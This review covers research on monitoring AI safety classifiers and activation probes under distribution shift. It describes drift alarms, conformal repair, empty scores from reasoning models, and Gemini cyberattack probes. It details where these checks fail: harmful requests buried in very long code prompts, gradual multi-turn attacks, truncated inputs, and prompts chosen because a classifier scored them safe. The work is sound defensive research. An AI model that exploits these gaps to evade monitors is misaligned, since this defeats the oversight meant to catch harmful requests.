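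In a separate experiment, Leong tested DeBERTa on a mix of harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations. This change in content alone raised the false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%, and recalibrating on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. The rate may be higher in practice, because Leong had first removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing.

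The main experiment also doesn't measure lost accuracy. The alarm comes fastest when the classifier still works. DeBERTa's threshold in a related test was 0.292, so if harmless prompts score near 0 and the new harmful ones near 1, each new prompt widens the gap by 0.01 and the alarm comes after about 30 prompts, close to the delays in the table. If the classifier mistook every new prompt for a harmless one, the scores would stay the same and there would be no alarm. Leong tried something close to this with 22 harmful prompts chosen because DeBERTa had scored them as safe, and DeBERTa's monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

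Smaller increases in harmful prompts are harder to detect. When Leong gradually raised the share of shifted prompts to 15%, the DeBERTa monitor detected the change in 33–57% of streams, depending on how the threshold was set. At 30%, it detected the change in every stream. Methods that accumulate small deviations over time did better in a simulation, where they detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts. But one of these methods, CUSUM, had a false-alarm rate of 6.6% on mixed harmless traffic in one run and nearly 100% in another, and Leong couldn't reconcile the two rates.

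### A repair that stopped working

After an alarm, Leong's system uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of plausible labels instead of a single answer. The set can contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither, and the system abstains unless the set contains exactly one label. The target coverage is 90%, meaning that 90% of the sets should contain the correct label.

The system decides which labels enter a set using a cut-off calculated from the classifier's errors on 300 labelled examples. It adjusts for the shift by reweighting these examples as it would for a covariate shift. The weights come from a domain classifier trained on the safety classifier's embeddings, the internal numbers that represent each prompt.

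For three of the four classifiers, all except DeBERTa, the domain classifier separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. It gave every old example almost no chance of being new, so all the weights were close to zero, and the software raised each to the minimum of 0.1. Because all 300 weights were then equal, each example had the same relative influence as it would without weights, and the reweighting had almost no effect.

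A perfect separation may not reflect a real difference. Leong randomly split harmless prompts into fake "old" and "new" groups and trained a domain classifier on their Text-Moderation embeddings. It was 94% accurate on the prompts it had trained on but no better than chance on prompts it hadn't seen. With 768 numbers per prompt and only 500 prompts, it could memorise which group each prompt was in. Llama Guard 3's embeddings have 4,096 numbers per prompt, which makes memorising even easier. Leong couldn't run this check on the two larger classifiers.

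Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions prevented the collapse. The compression used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions where the data vary most. On the red-team prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the collapse returned for both classifiers. Leong didn't measure the gain in coverage on the other shifts.

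Higher coverage may not mean better decisions. The weights change only the cut-off, so coverage can rise only if the system adds labels to its sets. A system that always listed both labels would have 100% coverage and abstain on every prompt. Leong didn't measure how often the system abstained. The labelled examples were also all harmless, while the new prompts all had the label "unsafe", so no weighting of the examples can show how the classifier errs on harmful prompts.

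### Missing scores that look like real ones

Some operators ask a general-purpose language model to rate each prompt from 0 to 1. Reasoning models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning counts towards the limit on output length. With a limit of 16 tokens (short pieces of text), none of o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned a valid score for any of 100 prompts. With a limit of 500 tokens, each model returned at least 99 valid scores, and those scores perfectly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

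Leong's software scored each empty reply as 1.0, so 12 of 31 models in an early screen seemed to give every prompt the maximum danger score. Leong first attributed this to how developers had trained the models. A default score of 0 would have let every harmful prompt through.

Default scores can also hide drift, because some prompts need more reasoning than others. At a limit of 80 tokens, o3 should give a valid score to over 99% of simple harmless prompts, according to Leong's fitted curve, but it validly scored only 13% of a set of longer, harmful ones. If the share of such harmful prompts rises from 0% to 20% and the software records empty replies as 0, only about 2.6% of the scores will be high, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap will be near 0.03 instead of 0.20. If the software records them as 1.0, harmless prompts that need more reasoning will look like a surge in harmful requests.

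Leong recommends treating empty replies as failures. Monitoring their frequency would also make sense, since a sudden rise means the traffic or the scoring system has changed.

Cutting off the input causes a similar problem. Leong's software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each text, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 long texts. The monitor still raised alarms, and if the texts arrived in random order, the short delays suggest that the classifiers gave unusual scores to the harmless text too. In the samples Leong checked from the other sets, 14–20% of the paraphrases and 20–30% of the Singlish prompts were refusals by the model meant to write them. Removing the identified refusals from the paraphrases changed the delays only slightly.

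### Activation probes in Gemini

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal states as its input. It takes little extra compute because the model computes those states anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but for most probes it included no long prompts. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code, with a short request at the start, at the end or before the last block of code.

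These are some of the error rates, in percent:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 |
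| Linear probe, peak | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 |

The linear probe that averages over all tokens fails on long prompts because a 100-token request makes up only about 0.01% of the average in a million-token prompt. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the other tokens in a long prompt can still outweigh the request. Adding long prompts to its training data almost eliminated the problem but made training 22 times as expensive.

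The rolling-window probe, trained only on short prompts, achieved nearly the same result. It scores each run of ten tokens and uses the highest score. Taking the maximum gives longer texts more chances to trigger a false alarm. One probe that used the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

Training the probes on multi-turn conversations didn't make them reliable on such conversations. Most still missed 22% to 36% of multi-turn attacks. The linear probe that uses the peak of a moving average missed only 5.4%, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

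Training each probe from 100 random starting points and keeping the best on validation data also lowered the error slightly, though the choice of probe design mattered far more. Passing the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe outputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, but the error bars were wide.

The overall error can be low even when a classifier has a serious weakness, because it gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, but its overall error was 3.5%. Training on long prompts lowered the overall error only to 2.4%.

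Kramár and colleagues report errors on harmful and harmless prompts separately, so a change in the share of harmful prompts can't distort the results, as it could in Leong's experiment. But they tested long prompts and multi-turn conversations in separate sets, not together, and the combination could be harder than either alone. Short windows suit a harmful request that sits in one place but may work less well in a long conversation that becomes harmful gradually.

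Updates to the language model may also cause drift. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) studies safety classifiers that developers train on embeddings from one version of a model and keep using after an update. Leong cites it as evidence that small changes in embeddings can destroy a classifier's accuracy while its confidence stays high. If an update coincided with a change in traffic, the operator would have two possible explanations for any alarm.

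### Separate alarms for different errors

Some newer monitors are designed to identify what is going wrong as well as detect a change. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) train two probes to estimate the probability that a safety classifier's decision was wrong, one on content the classifier passed and the other on content it blocked. The monitor tracks the two estimates separately, so an alarm indicates whether the classifier is missing more harmful content or blocking more harmless content.

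The monitor was tested on Llama Guard 3 by gradually adding content from ten categories that the probes hadn't been trained on, one category at a time. It raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category reached 11.5% of traffic, and the first alarm always correctly indicated missed harm. In 20 runs with content that the classifier wrongly blocked, the first alarm always indicated overblocking.

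The new monitor's main advantage is its diagnosis. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores also detected all 100 changes, slightly later, at 13.4% of traffic. The test raised no false alarms on harmless streams, while the new monitor raised 14 in 90.

Sandoval and Topcu didn't test a simultaneous rise in both kinds of error, but they added several categories in sequence, updating the reference after each repair. In two of the five sequences, a later category triggered no alarm because the reference already contained so much earlier harmful content that the new category didn't change the monitored counts. Without an alarm, nobody labelled the new content, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

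*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) runs several monitors in parallel on a classifier of toxic online comments. Between earlier and later comments, the overall change in text was 0.08, well below the alarm threshold of 0.30, and the share of comments that the classifier predicted to be toxic barely changed. But attacks on people's identities rose by 3.3 percentage points and toxic comments that the classifier missed rose by 1.2 points, which set off the monitors for both.

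This is a plausible example of a harmful change that broad statistics miss, but the comparison between monitors is weak. Xin and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and didn't match the monitors' false-alarm rates, so the text monitor might also have responded at a lower threshold. They also sampled comments by label, and their results imply that about half of the later comments were toxic, so the experiment can't show how the real share of toxic comments changed. The monitor for missed toxic comments needs correct labels.

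### A probe under two controlled shifts

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tests a monitor on single shifts and on combinations of them. The monitor detects mistakes in a simple memory task rather than harmful content. A language model receives a list that pairs names with actions, then some distracting text, then a question about one name. A probe predicts the correct action from the model's internal state. If the probe's prediction differs from the model's answer, the answer is probably wrong.

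The researchers trained the probe once, then changed the vocabulary, the style of the distracting text or the amount of distraction. They also combined the new style with each of the other changes. The table gives the probe's AUROC advantage, in percentage points, over using the model's own confidence to detect mistakes:

| Shift | Average of five models | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| New vocabulary | 12.4 | 3.9 |
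| New style | 11.9 | 3.2 |
| New amount of distraction | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| New vocabulary and style | 10.5 | −8.1 |
| New amount and style | 11.8 | −14.9 |

For five of the six models, the probe still outperformed the model's confidence when two shifts occurred together. For OLMoE, the probe outperformed confidence under each shift alone but did worse under both combinations, so this failure was not visible in the single-shift tests.

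The probe's advantage before any shift was also smallest on OLMoE, at 1.8 points, and Ravulapalli and colleagues give no margins of error for the individual results. The scores compare the probe with the model's confidence, so part of the drop could come from the model's confidence predicting its mistakes better, rather than from the probe getting worse.
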